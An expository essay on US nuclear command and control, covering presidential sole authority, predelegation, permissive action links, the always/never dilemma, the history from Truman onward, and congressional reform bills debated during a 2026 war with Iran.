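# Who may order nuclear use: central authority, advance delegation and locks on the weapons

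## Authority, possession and ability: the three things to be controlled

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, rules, communications and devices through which a state decides whether to use its nuclear weapons, passes that decision to its forces, and prevents anyone from using the weapons without authorization. In the United States, only the President may order nuclear use, a rule called *sole authority*. The Department of Defense directive *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013, amended through 2022) states this rule as policy. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, dates the rule's first formal statement to 1948.

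Leaders of nuclear-armed states have wanted to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves, but they have also wanted the weapons to remain usable if an enemy kills them or cuts their communications. These aims conflict, and much of the system of procedures and devices for controlling nuclear weapons exists because of that. In the United States, Harry Truman took control of the decision in August 1945, Dwight Eisenhower gave some commanders authority in advance during the 1950s, and John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for some of the weapons in the early 1960s.

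### The nuclear threshold

The *nuclear threshold* is the line between fighting without nuclear weapons and using the first one. Strategists also call it the firebreak, after the strip of bare ground that stops a forest fire from spreading. Nothing physical marks the line. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Schelling (2005) explained it as a convention that holds because everyone expects it to hold. He pointed out that by the end of Eisenhower's presidency, designers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Some military planners thought these small weapons should escape the stigma of Hiroshima, but they never did.

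Schelling had heard two reasons why using even a very small nuclear weapon would cross the line between conventional and nuclear war. One was that nuclear weapons are simply different in kind, and that anyone who has to ask will not understand. The other was that both sides in a war can recognise a ban on all nuclear weapons without discussing it, whereas a rule allowing small ones has no natural limit, because somebody has to settle how small, where and against whom during the fighting. Opponents of the neutron bomb, a low-yield weapon that kills mainly by radiation, relied on this second argument. They feared that commanders would be tempted to use it where other nuclear weapons were off limits, and that its use would wear the line away.

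If this is right, the first nuclear use differs in kind from choosing a munition. An artillery officer picks a shell for its effect on the target. The first nuclear shell would also change what the enemy, the allies and every later government expect, and the officer has neither the information nor the standing to answer for that. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, rejected the premise in 1953, calling the distinction between nuclear and other weapons false. A policy document that Eisenhower approved later that year described nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". On that view there is much less reason to keep the decision away from commanders. Lyndon Johnson took the opposite view in September 1964, calling nuclear use "a political decision of the highest order". Schelling thought the 1953 wording was more rhetoric than fact, and the record supports him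 because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

Truman had reasoned much as Johnson later did. According to the Chicago Council's *Most Americans Are Uncomfortable with Policy of Sole Authority*, he believed that the weapons were political and therefore belonged under a political office. The argument from the threshold supports having a political leader decide instead of a general, but it doesn't explain why one leader should decide alone. In a 1962 conversation that Knight-Boyle quotes, Kennedy admitted to the Danish foreign minister that logic did not require the President to decide, and said that "History had given him this power."

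### Who holds what

Control of a nuclear weapon involves three separate things, and different people can hold each of them.

*Release authority* is the right to order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, the US President can order first use or retaliation without anyone's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers may question whether an order complies with the laws of armed conflict, but the Service expects such questions to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

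*Custody* is the physical possession and guarding of a weapon. A leader can grant custody without granting any right to use the weapon. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), for example, cites the American statute that lets the President direct civilian agencies to deliver weapons to the Defense Department, which is a decision about who holds them. Custody can also be separate from the means of delivery. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes a NATO arrangement in which an American unit guards the weapon and an allied unit has the means of delivering it. The Americans hand the weapon over only after valid orders arrive through both NATO and American commanders.

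*Ability* means being physically able to make the weapon work. A pilot on alert beside an aircraft that carries a nuclear bomb with no coded lock has the ability to use it but not the authority. He knows how to arm the bomb and reach the target. His orders forbid him to take off without an instruction from above, but no device in the bomb would stop him if he went anyway. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) describes whole arsenals in this condition, whose operators have the ability to fire at any time, "even if not the authority".

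If the bomb has a *permissive action link* (PAL), a lock that opens only to a code from headquarters, the pilot still has the bomb and the same orders, but he cannot use it without the code. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers's comparison of nuclear and cyber command, classes PALs among the systems that separate possession from usability. The President, by contrast, has all the authority but cannot fire anything. The codes he carries on a card prove his identity to the officers who will pass on his order.

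No state can keep ability at the top for ever, because soldiers, sailors and aircrew are the ones who deliver the weapons. Arceneaux therefore sorts states by *when* they let ability go: in peacetime, early in a crisis, or late in one. (The political scientist Peter Feaver's names for systems that keep authority and codes at the top, and for systems that pass them down, are *assertive* and *delegative* control.)

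### From the leader to the crew

The chain of command is the line of authority along which binding orders pass. In outline, it runs from the head of government to a senior commander, who may be responsible for a theatre such as Europe or for all long-range forces, and then to the crew of a missile silo, submarine or aircraft. An American nuclear order travels down it as an *Emergency Action Message*, a short coded message to the forces. Under the procedures in *Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter, the crews of land-based and submarine missiles cannot launch without a code from outside, and bomber crews need one to use their bombs and cruise missiles. The *two-person rule*, which forbids anyone to perform a critical nuclear task alone, applies wherever people have access to a weapon.

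High military rank does not by itself give an officer authority to order nuclear use. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the highest-ranking American officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch but not in the chain of command. He would advise the President and join the conference that authenticates the order, but he had no power to authorize a launch.

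The crew at the bottom of the chain of command can check whether a message carries the right codes, but not who composed it. Anyone further up who holds everything needed for a valid order therefore has, in practice, the ability to bring about nuclear use, even if he never comes near a weapon. Feaver and Geers apply this to *predelegation*, which is advance permission for commanders to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions without a new order (Eisenhower's instructions of the late 1950s are the leading example). A commander with this permission must be able to act when he cannot reach Washington, so he must already have whatever a valid order requires. He could therefore also make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone below him, and the only remaining protection is that he keeps to the stated conditions.

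### Safety and use control

*Safety* measures guard against accidents, such as a fire on a bomber carrying nuclear bombs, while *use control* relies on different devices to guard against deliberate unauthorized use, such as an officer launching a missile without orders. The Department of Defense directive treats them separately: weapons in an accident must not produce a nuclear explosion, nobody may arm or launch one inadvertently, and nobody may do so deliberately except on orders from competent authority. A further standard covers physical security. The Department of Energy's glossary entry for *Deliberate Unauthorized Use (DUU)* includes the theft of a weapon as well as its detonation.

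Modern American warheads use two kinds of safety component. A *stronglink* is a switch that keeps electrical energy away from the firing circuit until it receives a particular pattern of long and short pulses, which designers choose so that lightning or static electricity will not reproduce it. A *weaklink* is a part that the weapon needs in order to fire and that fails early in a fire or crash, so the weapon can no longer fire by the time the stronglink gives way. The Pentagon's design criteria limit the chance of a premature nuclear explosion to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million for each accident.

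These figures do not measure the risk that the officer will use a weapon without authorization. A stronglink distinguishes a deliberate human signal from a lightning strike, but it takes coded locks, guards and the two-person rule to stop an unauthorized person from sending that signal. It is also much harder to put a probability on a person's intentions than on an electrical fault. Officially, use control has to "prevent or delay" unauthorized use, so a lock that only delays a thief until guards retake the weapon has done part of its job. The Department of Defense defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, with no absolute assurance that it will not happen.

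Some devices protect against both accidents and unauthorized use. A sensor that lets a warhead arm only after detecting the accelerations of flight helps prevent a detonation if the warhead falls from a loading cart or if a thief tries to set it off on a workbench.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorizes it, and must never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this requirement the always/never rule. Feaver's phrase, the *always/never dilemma*, is more accurate, because steps toward meeting one half often make the other harder to meet. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied American nuclear accidents, wrote in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* that the military commands had "been asked to do the impossible".

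The coded lock shows how the conflict arises. Without the code, neither a thief nor a disobedient crew can use the weapon. But if an enemy destroys the headquarters that holds the code before it can send anything, a loyal crew cannot use the weapon either, even if the leader wanted it fired. Giving the crew the code beforehand would solve this problem, but it would also restore the ability that the lock took away. Storing the code with commanders halfway down the chain of command is a compromise. Fewer people could misuse it than if every crew had it, and an enemy would have to destroy more places than if only the capital had it.

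Procedures involve the same trade-off. Predelegation speeds up the response to an attack by removing a layer of approval, but that layer is also a check on unwanted use. Close supervision from the top strengthens the check but slows the response and increases exposure to a first strike. Safety features have drawbacks too. Insensitive high explosive, which is very hard to set off by accident, is heavier and bulkier than ordinary high explosive, and some weapons have no room for it.

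Spending on communications that can survive an attack can partly ease the dilemma, because the leader can then keep the codes and still send them to the crews. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an official estimate of $154 billion for sustaining and modernizing the American network of warning systems, command posts and communications from 2025 through 2034. Feaver and Geers argue that a network able to withstand every worst case would be prohibitively expensive even if engineers could build it, whereas predelegation costs essentially nothing. Predelegation must owe some of its appeal to that difference in cost.

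They also add a third demand, civilian control, which turns the dilemma into a trilemma. If a group of generals had standing permission to fire and followed its terms perfectly, their weapons would always work when needed and would never go off without authority. But no elected leader would have made the decision when the weapons were fired. How well a system meets the "never" requirement therefore depends on whose permission counts.

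### Decapitation

*Decapitation* is an attack that kills the leaders, or cuts them off from their forces, before they can order a response. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, describes sole authority, under which only one person may order nuclear use, as one of several safeguards against rogue commanders and against mistakes in silos, submarines and bombers. But it also makes the problem of decapitation worse, because an attacker has to kill or cut off only one person. The law provides successors if the president dies, but Feaver and Geers doubt that succession would happen fast enough, or that more than a handful of the people in line would be ready to manage a nuclear war.

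Missiles made this a practical worry. A bomber needed hours to fly between continents, but a long-range missile from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that time. To retaliate before the missiles land, the United States would have to detect them, assess the warning, assemble the advisers, obtain a decision, send the order and launch. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts think this would leave the President less than ten minutes to take in the facts and decide.

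Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, describes two broad ways to ensure an authorized retaliation. Leaders can survive long enough to give the order, either after riding out the attack or while the enemy's missiles are still in the air (*launch under attack*), or they can delegate the authority in advance (*predelegation*). Launch under attack depends on warnings, which can be false. At three in the morning on 9 November 1979, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the President's national security adviser, took a call reporting a large-scale Soviet attack. A second call confirmed the report, but a third declared it a false alarm.

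Decapitation may never have been likely. According to Davis, a former Pentagon official, the most credible studies of the mid-1980s expected devastating American retaliation even after a Soviet first strike, though perhaps a less coherent one. He also notes that Soviet leaders had little faith in a surprise attack launched outside a crisis. Missile submarines at sea might well survive an attack on land, which gives a president some time to wait. But nobody could be certain that the command system would keep working under attack, and an enemy who believed it would fail had a reason to strike first. Davis now recommends that the United States plan on the assumption that it could delay its response to a surprise attack for many hours. That would remove most of the case for haste, as long as someone with release authority was still alive by then and could reach the forces.

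## Choosing who may order nuclear use

The directive to drop atomic bombs on Japan went out on the authority of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff. Truman never gave an order to bomb Hiroshima. On 22 July 1945 Marshall told his deputy to draft the directive for Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces in the Pacific. Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote the text. Spaatz's airmen were to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as the weather let them see the target after about 3 August, and to drop more "as soon as made ready by the project staff". Stimson approved the draft unchanged.

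Truman knew about the plan and favoured it, but he had inherited it. The memorandum that introduced him to the project in April 1945 treated the bomb's use as settled and named Japan as the target. On 31 July Stimson wrote to him that the bomb might be dropped as early as 1 August, which Stimson had learned only on 30 July. Truman heard about Hiroshima over lunch on the ship home from the Potsdam conference. In his memoirs he insisted that the final decision had been his, but Groves remembered the President's part as "one of noninterference". The documents that Knight-Boyle assembles fit Groves's account better. The historian Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making* (NC3 means nuclear command, control and communications), credits Truman with passive assent at most. He finds it unclear whether Truman knew that a second bomb would follow so soon.

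The directive covered every bomb the project could deliver, so the crew that bombed Nagasaki on 9 August needed no new order. The next day Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready for the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall replied in handwriting: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." Early that morning, Japan had offered to surrender. Truman told his cabinet that the war would go on at its present intensity, but without atomic bombs. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible, and that he didn't like killing "all those kids".

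Marshall's note took a power away from the generals by making the President's consent necessary. In August 1945 nobody had much reason to ask whether his consent should also be sufficient, so that he could order a strike without anyone else's agreement. Most later reform proposals would still require the President's consent but limit his power to order a strike alone.

### The custody dispute and NSC-30

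In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which transferred the atomic programme from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission, a body of five civilians whom the President appointed. Section 6 let the President direct the Commission to deliver weapons to the military for whatever use he thought national defence required. Officials later cited the Act as the legal basis for the President's control of nuclear use, but section 6 governed the delivery of weapons and did not require his approval each time the military used one.

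The gap hardly mattered while the Commission kept the bombs. They had no locks, so anyone who had one could detonate it, and Truman controlled their use by not handing them over to the military. The 1948 argument over who should hold the bombs was therefore in effect about who could use them.

The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June of that year. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, thought atomic war with the Soviets was inevitable and wanted the armed forces to hold the weapons they might have to use. When he raised this on 15 July, Truman answered that he meant to decide himself when to drop a bomb and would not leave it to "some dashing lieutenant colonel". Six days later Truman heard both sides at a formal meeting and again refused. He told them the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people, so the government had to treat it differently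 from rifles and cannon.

On 16 September 1948 the National Security Council, the President's committee of senior foreign-policy and defence officials, adopted the conclusions of a paper called NSC-30. Under these, the President would decide on the use of atomic weapons in war "when he considers such decision to be required". This is the founding text of sole authority. It kept the decision out of the hands of officers such as a lieutenant colonel, and it also left the President free to decide without anyone's agreement. Truman's arguments in July supported only the restriction on officers.

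The armed forces began to take custody of the weapons a few years later, and the President's power to withhold delivery then lost most of its practical value. From that point, presidential control over nuclear use had to depend on the policy in NSC-30 instead of civilian possession of the weapons.

### From preventing use to responding in time

In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither the United States nor Britain would use the bomb against a third party without the other's consent. The 1946 Act ended that arrangement along with the rest of atomic cooperation with Britain. The British tried to recover it during the Korean War, after Truman told a press conference in November 1950 that nuclear use was under active consideration. Prime Minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington to seek a written promise of consultation, but received only a statement that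 the President desired to keep him informed.

The reason, according to a State Department paper of April 1951, was that commitments to others should "in no way" limit the President's authority to order atomic weapons into use. Less than three years earlier, Truman had instead been defending his power to withhold the bomb. Eisenhower took the same position as the 1951 paper. In 1958 he accepted procedures for a joint decision with Britain, but they depended on the circumstances at the time. In NATO's 1962 guidelines, the American and British promise to consult applied only "if time permits".

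Missiles then gave a stronger reason to have one person decide. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) writes that the American procedure has two virtues. It keeps the decision away from the military, and it allows a response while enemy missiles are still in flight. The official case now rests mainly on the second. In some high-threat situations, Blair writes, the President may get a 30-second briefing and then have six minutes or less to decide, a pressure he calls "jamming". William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense, and Tom Collina have argued that speed played no part in the original reasons for giving this power to one person.

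The change of reason matters because preventing unnecessary use and answering an attack within minutes call for different arrangements. Requiring a second or third person's consent helps prevent unnecessary use, but each added consent is another step that could fail when a response is needed within minutes. But speed is a reason for sole authority only when an attack is under way. In November 2017, the Senate held its first hearing on nuclear command in 41 years. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, described three situations in which a president might consider nuclear use: missiles are on their way or about to be, there are signs that an enemy is contemplating an attack, or there is no apparent threat. The law professor Rudesill, in *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, observes that the system suits only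 the case of missiles on their way. He expects an actual nuclear decision to look more like the planning of the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden, which officials worked through in the National Security Council.

### What rests on law and what on policy

American officials have often described sole authority as a matter of law. On 30 November 1950, after Truman's remarks about Korea, the White House announced that "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atomic bomb". (Knight-Boyle dates this statement to 1946, apparently by mistake.) The 1951 State Department paper also claimed that the President held this power "by statute".

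Wellerstein disagrees, and the text of the 1946 Act supports him. No American statute specifies who may order nuclear use or how, and the 1954 revision of the Act did not change that. The Constitution makes the President commander-in-chief and gives Congress the power to declare war, and it is far from obvious which of these powers covers a first nuclear strike. Wellerstein thinks the legal arguments were made later to justify an existing practice.

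The president's sole authority to order nuclear use rests on a policy that successive presidents have restated, backed by their power as commander in chief. A president could adopt a rule requiring another official's consent, but he or his successor could drop it just as easily, so Rudesill wants any new rule in a statute.

The Secretary of Defense does not have to confirm a nuclear order, though many people believe he does. A 1986 law puts him in the normal chain of command but lets the President direct otherwise. Perry, a former Secretary, has confirmed that the Secretary's role in nuclear use is advisory.

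The remaining safeguard is the duty of officers to refuse an illegal order. Kehler told Knight-Boyle he could not imagine senior commanders simply carrying one out, though he conceded that it was theoretically possible. Blair gives several reasons to doubt this safeguard. The Pentagon's war room normally sends the order directly to the launch crews and Strategic Command at the same time, so a countermanding order would almost certainly arrive too late. A disastrous order may also be legal, in which case the duty to refuse doesn't apply. Military lawyers have already approved the target plans for use under certain circumstances, and officers spend their careers learning to obey civilians.

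The law might permit even a strike that kills millions of civilians. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon official, told Knight-Boyle that a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians and save 170 million Americans would be proportionate and therefore lawful, provided somebody could demonstrate that it would save them. Weaver worries little about a president who goes mad in peacetime, but he sees much less protection against one who acts erratically during a war, when a strike is easier to justify legally.

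Relying on soldiers to refuse a president's order is also awkward, because it reverses the civilian restraint on the military that Truman wanted. Wellerstein asks those who are content with this safeguard why they would not write it down. Either a rule should name who may stop a president, or officers should know that no one may.

### Keeping one leader

Defenders of the present system argue first that it allows a fast response and then that it strengthens deterrence. An enemy who knew that two people had to agree might try to kill one of them, or might gamble that they would disagree. Wellerstein takes this seriously but points out that governments have accepted coded locks and two-person rules, which also complicate a launch. He adds that any shared system could revert to a single decider under conditions fixed in advance, so that an enemy would gain nothing by killing the second person.

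Some people hold that only one person acting alone can be decisive enough to order nuclear use. Wellerstein traces this view to Plato's argument that a ship needs one captain, which Plato used to recommend dictatorship. Research on small groups might settle how much a second or third person slows or improves a decision, but Wellerstein has not seen anyone in the nuclear debate use that research.

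The oldest argument for letting the president alone order nuclear use is that it keeps the decision under civilian control. This argument had force, because presidents several times resisted more bellicose military advice through the 1960s. But requiring two civilians to agree would keep the decision from the generals at least as well.

Blair would leave the decision to retaliate with the President but change the forces and rules. He proposes eliminating land-based missiles, which an enemy could destroy in their silos, and giving up launch on warning, the option of firing before incoming warheads arrive. Submarines can wait months for instructions. The money saved on replacement weapons could go toward protecting communications, and in an emergency the President and his successors would move quickly to command posts that could survive. Blair would also ban the first use of nuclear weapons,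 preferably by law, because a president who broke a law could be held accountable and even impeached.

Perry and Collina favour the milder step of taking the land-based missiles off alert. Weaver objects that the guidance system of the Minuteman, the current American silo missile, needs to run continuously and often fails to restart after crews shut it down for maintenance. He also argues that if Russia and the United States both took their missiles off alert, each would race to restore them in a crisis, and whichever finished first would have an incentive to strike. Neither objection applies to Blair's plan to scrap the silo missiles altogether, but another of Weaver's arguments does. In a crisis, he says, the United States would put bombers on alert and send more submarines to sea, so losing the silos would matter less and the pressure to launch on warning would fall without any reform.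 Knight-Boyle replies that an enemy may see those preparations as a step toward war.

The ban on first use might make allies doubt their protection if they rely on an American nuclear threat to deter a conventional invasion. It would also do nothing to prevent a bad decision after someone else had used nuclear weapons first. Wellerstein asks whether the President would be free to order any nuclear response after a terrorist bomb, or after a small hostile state fired a single missile that broke up in flight.

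### A second official's consent

Something like a second consent may have existed briefly in 1974. As Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger reportedly told the Pentagon to check with them before carrying out any strange order from Nixon. Blair thinks this may have been prudent but was legally dubious, unreliable and a bad precedent.

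Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security scholars, have proposed formal checks on orders for first use. The Secretary of Defense would certify that the order came from the President, and the Attorney General would certify that it was legal. Neither requirement would apply under enemy attack. Blair counts this among the strongest proposals of its kind, partly because the Defense Secretary's certification would help guard against an intruder who broke into the network and faked a presidential order. He warns that the Attorney General's certification would be a formality unless lawyers worked out firm guidelines beforehand.

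*The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, which Representative Scott Peters introduced as H.R. 3564, adopts a simpler form of the idea. It would bar federal spending on a first nuclear strike unless the President decided that the strike was in the country's best interests and the Secretary of Defense certified to five congressional leaders that the decision was "valid and legal". The leaders would have no vote. The Secretary would have to send the certification within the seven days before the strike, but the bill sets no minimum interval, so he could send it minutes ahead.

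The bill's exceptions are wide. The Secretary need not certify anything if Congress has declared war, if anyone has attacked the United States or an ally with nuclear weapons, or in a "launch-on-warning scenario". The bill defines that scenario as the detection of a missile on course for American or allied territory, and does not require the missile to carry a nuclear warhead. Read literally, the bill would waive certification if a single conventional missile were detected heading for a NATO member.

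Knight-Boyle's main objection to all such schemes is about who the second person would be. The usual candidate is the Secretary of Defense, but a president is unlikely to have chosen an opponent for that post. A real veto would also let an unelected official overrule the elected commander-in-chief, which she considers constitutionally and democratically doubtful. The Secretary may also be dead or out of reach when a decision is needed, or may disagree with the President while an attack is under way.

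Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, would instead require the President's first two successors to agree to the order. These are normally the Vice President and the House Speaker. If nobody could reach them within a reasonable time, the President would decide alone. This answers much of Knight-Boyle's criticism, because both are elected, the President cannot dismiss them, and the death of either would not paralyse the country. But it creates a new constitutional problem, because the Speaker belongs to the legislature and would be taking part in military command. A determined president might also get around the requirement by making the two hard to reach.

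Defenders of the present system already count on unelected officers to refuse an illegal order, which weakens the complaint about unelected officials. A formal rule would change who refuses and on what grounds, but it would not by itself change anyone's physical ability to launch. Neither H.R. 3564 nor the Betts and Waxman plan, as Knight-Boyle and Blair describe it, puts a second person's code into the launch message. If the President's own authentication is enough to start the transmission, a missing certificate would not stop it unless someone in the war room insisted on seeing the certificate.

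### A vote of Congress

Proposals to give Congress the decision on first use go back at least to 1972, when Representative Ron Dellums introduced a short measure requiring Congress to authorize it in advance. In 1975 Jeremy Stone, the president of the Federation of American Scientists, suggested that approval by a majority of a committee of congressional leaders would be enough.

The current version is the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the House as H.R. 669 on 23 January 2025. Legiplex's *Us Congress House Bill HB669* lists S. 192 as the Senate companion, which Senator Ed Markey champions. The bill would bar federal spending on a first-use strike unless Congress has declared war in a declaration that "expressly authorizes such strike". A strike counts as first use unless the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the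 Joint Chiefs of Staff have first confirmed to the President a nuclear strike on the United States, its territories or certain allies.

An earlier form of the bill, from 2017, prohibited the President from using the armed forces for such a strike. The present text withholds the money instead, and Congress's authority is strongest over spending. A spending ban cannot physically prevent the use of weapons that Congress has already paid for. It would make the order illegal and give officers a clear reason to refuse it, so it has the weaknesses Blair sees in refusal. A clear statute would still help officers more than the general law of war does, because a commander can tell whether Congress has declared war more easily than he can judge whether a strike is proportionate.

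The case for the bill is constitutional. A first nuclear strike would begin a war or transform one, and only Congress may declare war. Members of Congress are also elected, so the objection that the Secretary of Defense is unelected does not apply to them.

Critics object most often to the delay. Blair pictures a North Korean attack that looks imminent and irrevocable, with no time for Congress to vote. He adds that if Congress did authorize a strike and the crisis then dragged on or changed direction, the President would keep the authorization and could still make a terrible decision alone. Wellerstein suspects that nobody who backs these bills expects Congress ever to authorize a strike, which would make the bills in effect a ban on first use. He also notes that members of Congress have sometimes been more warlike than the President.

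The line between first use and retaliation is also hard to draw. H.R. 669 counts a launch as retaliation only after confirmation that there "has been" a nuclear strike. If enemy missiles are in the air but none has landed, a lawyer could argue that there has been no strike yet and that launching on warning would be illegal first use. Peters's bill avoids this by exempting launch on warning, but the exemption creates the loophole for conventional missiles. Defining an attack narrowly restricts the President during the minutes for which the present system exists, but under a broad definition a false alarm or a minor missile would be enough to remove the check.

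Congress's authority to legislate here depends on what it tries to do. Blair thinks Congress has considerable standing to forbid first use but considers it debatable whether it can dictate the chain of command inside the executive branch. By that reasoning, H.R. 669 is constitutionally safer than a rule that names a second official. Knight-Boyle is more doubtful that Congress can ban first use, especially once a war has begun, because a ban would then limit how the commander-in-chief may fight it. Rudesill argues that the constitutional case for Congress has grown stronger since the Cold War. Congress already prescribes how presidents must decide on covert action and foreign intelligence surveillance, which it once left almost entirely to the executive. He proposes a similar law for nuclear weapons. A president could use them against an attack that was under way or imminent. Otherwise, the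 responsible officials would first have to use the available time to weigh nuclear and non-nuclear options and find that non-nuclear weapons would not suffice.

Rudesill admits that no statute is guaranteed to stop a president who is determined to strike. But his plan fits the situations in Kehler's testimony better than the bills do, because it depends on whether there is time to deliberate and doesn't require anyone to determine who used nuclear weapons first. In practice, the President and his advisers will still be the ones who judge whether an attack is imminent.

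Blair has also suggested a lighter role for Congress. The Secretary of Defense would have to brief congressional leaders on nuclear war plans and any step toward carrying them out, and tell the President and Vice President if the planning departed from the leaders' consensus. If the President went ahead with a first strike anyway, the Vice President could consider invoking the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the procedure for removing a president who is unable to do his job.

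### The Iran war and the bills in 2026

Public unease about sole authority predates the latest war. In a joint poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, which the Council published in August 2023, 61 percent of Americans were "somewhat" or "very" uncomfortable with the President's having this power. That figure does not measure support for any alternative to the present rule.

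On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The next day Jacobson (2026) reported in *Iran attacks prompt renewed push in Congress over war powers* that Congress last declared war in the Second World War, that presidents have since relied on their power as commander-in-chief, and that Congress has never overridden a veto of a war powers resolution. Five weeks later, in *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, Peters (2026) used the attack to argue for his bill. In May Slovic and McDermott (2026) contended in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that Donald Trump had many of the psychological traits that could lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely.

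Trump's own statements added to the argument. A coalition of more than 200 civil society groups collected them in an appeal to Congress on 30 October, covered by the advocacy-minded news site Common Dreams in *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*. On 7 April he had declared that "a whole civilization will die tonight", and on 8 June he spoke of "the ultimate alternative, hopefully never to be used again". On 15 October he said he would not use nuclear weapons against Iran, but the groups were not reassured because he had changed policy so often. On 2 November the conservative commentator Tucker Carlson, an opponent of the war, warned that Trump might consider a nuclear strike. Common Dreams' *To Avoid 'Unconscionable Horror,' Trump Called to 'Unequivocally Rule Out' Nuclear Attack* (2026) reported calls from across the political spectrum for him to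 rule one out.

None of this is good evidence that Trump intended a strike, but it illustrates how little outsiders can know about a president's intentions under sole authority. No rule requires a president to tell Congress that he is considering nuclear use, so Trump's critics could only interpret his remarks.

Congress had not declared war, so if H.R. 669 had been law, a nuclear strike on Iran would have been illegal without a confirmed nuclear attack on the United States or a listed ally. Peters's bill would have allowed the strike if Trump's Secretary of Defense had issued a certificate, or if an Iranian missile had been on course for Turkey, a NATO member.

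The votes on the conventional war suggest how such a law would fare. *Trump's Iran War Raises a Midterm Question* (Rodgers, 2026) reports that on 23 July the House voted 214 to 208 to direct the President to withdraw American forces from the fighting, and that a parallel effort in the Senate failed by 47 to 49. According to Common Dreams, the full Congress did pass a resolution during 2026 ordering an end to hostilities, but the war continued. Jacobson explains that the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to stop fighting within 60 days unless Congress permits more, but the Iran war outlasted that limit by months. In practice, opponents needed a majority to end a war the President had already begun. Under H.R. 669, a president would instead need a majority before using nuclear weapons first. To enact it, however, its supporters would have to get the bill past the president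 whose power it limits.

They have been trying since 2016. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists the 2017 and 2019 versions as dead, and the 2021 version went to committee. The next version had 30 cosponsors, all Democrats. It was referred to committee the day it was introduced and went no further, according to ProPublica's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2023*. H.R. 669 was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*. Peters's bill was still in committee in June, according to the tracker's page on *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*.

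The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, while the Iran war was still going on. Anderson (2026) calculates in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that they will still lack the votes to overcome a Senate filibuster on their own, and will fall far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. He expects them to attach limits on the war to legislation that Trump would be reluctant to veto, probably with some Republican help. Sponsors of a nuclear bill would face the same obstacles. Any bill still in committee lapses when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors must then reintroduce it.

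## Carrying the order from the leader to the weapon

*A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, is about the President's sole authority to order nuclear use. That authority does not let him launch a weapon himself. At a 2017 Senate hearing, Kehler said that nothing in the system happens automatically, and Feaver said that a president can only give an authenticated order for others to carry out. About 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space support him in giving that order, according to one estimate the Congressional Research Service cites. Much of the procedure is secret, and the public accounts disagree on some details.

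### Warning and conference

The military designed the procedure around a missile attack on the United States. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a large rocket almost as soon as it fires. Ground stations pass the data to Strategic Command in Omaha, to the Pentagon's war room, and to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado. Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command then tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. About ten minutes after launch, according to Knight-Boyle, radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can start to confirm or contradict the satellite data. The military wants both readings because infrared sensors and radars work on different principles, so one fault is unlikely to affect both.

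The warning teams have no say over nuclear use, but they can keep the question from reaching the President by judging an alarm to be false. Feaver told the senators that there were too many close calls in the Cold War and that human judgement ended them. Blair writes that even the most serious of those alarms never reached the President. But by 2018, officers had more missile launches to track and found them harder to assess, and over the previous decade or so they had notified presidents several times of a possible attack in progress. Newer weapons make the job harder still. Nobody can tell from a missile's flight whether it carries a nuclear warhead, and a hypersonic glide vehicle can change course after leaving its rocket, so the teams may not know its target.

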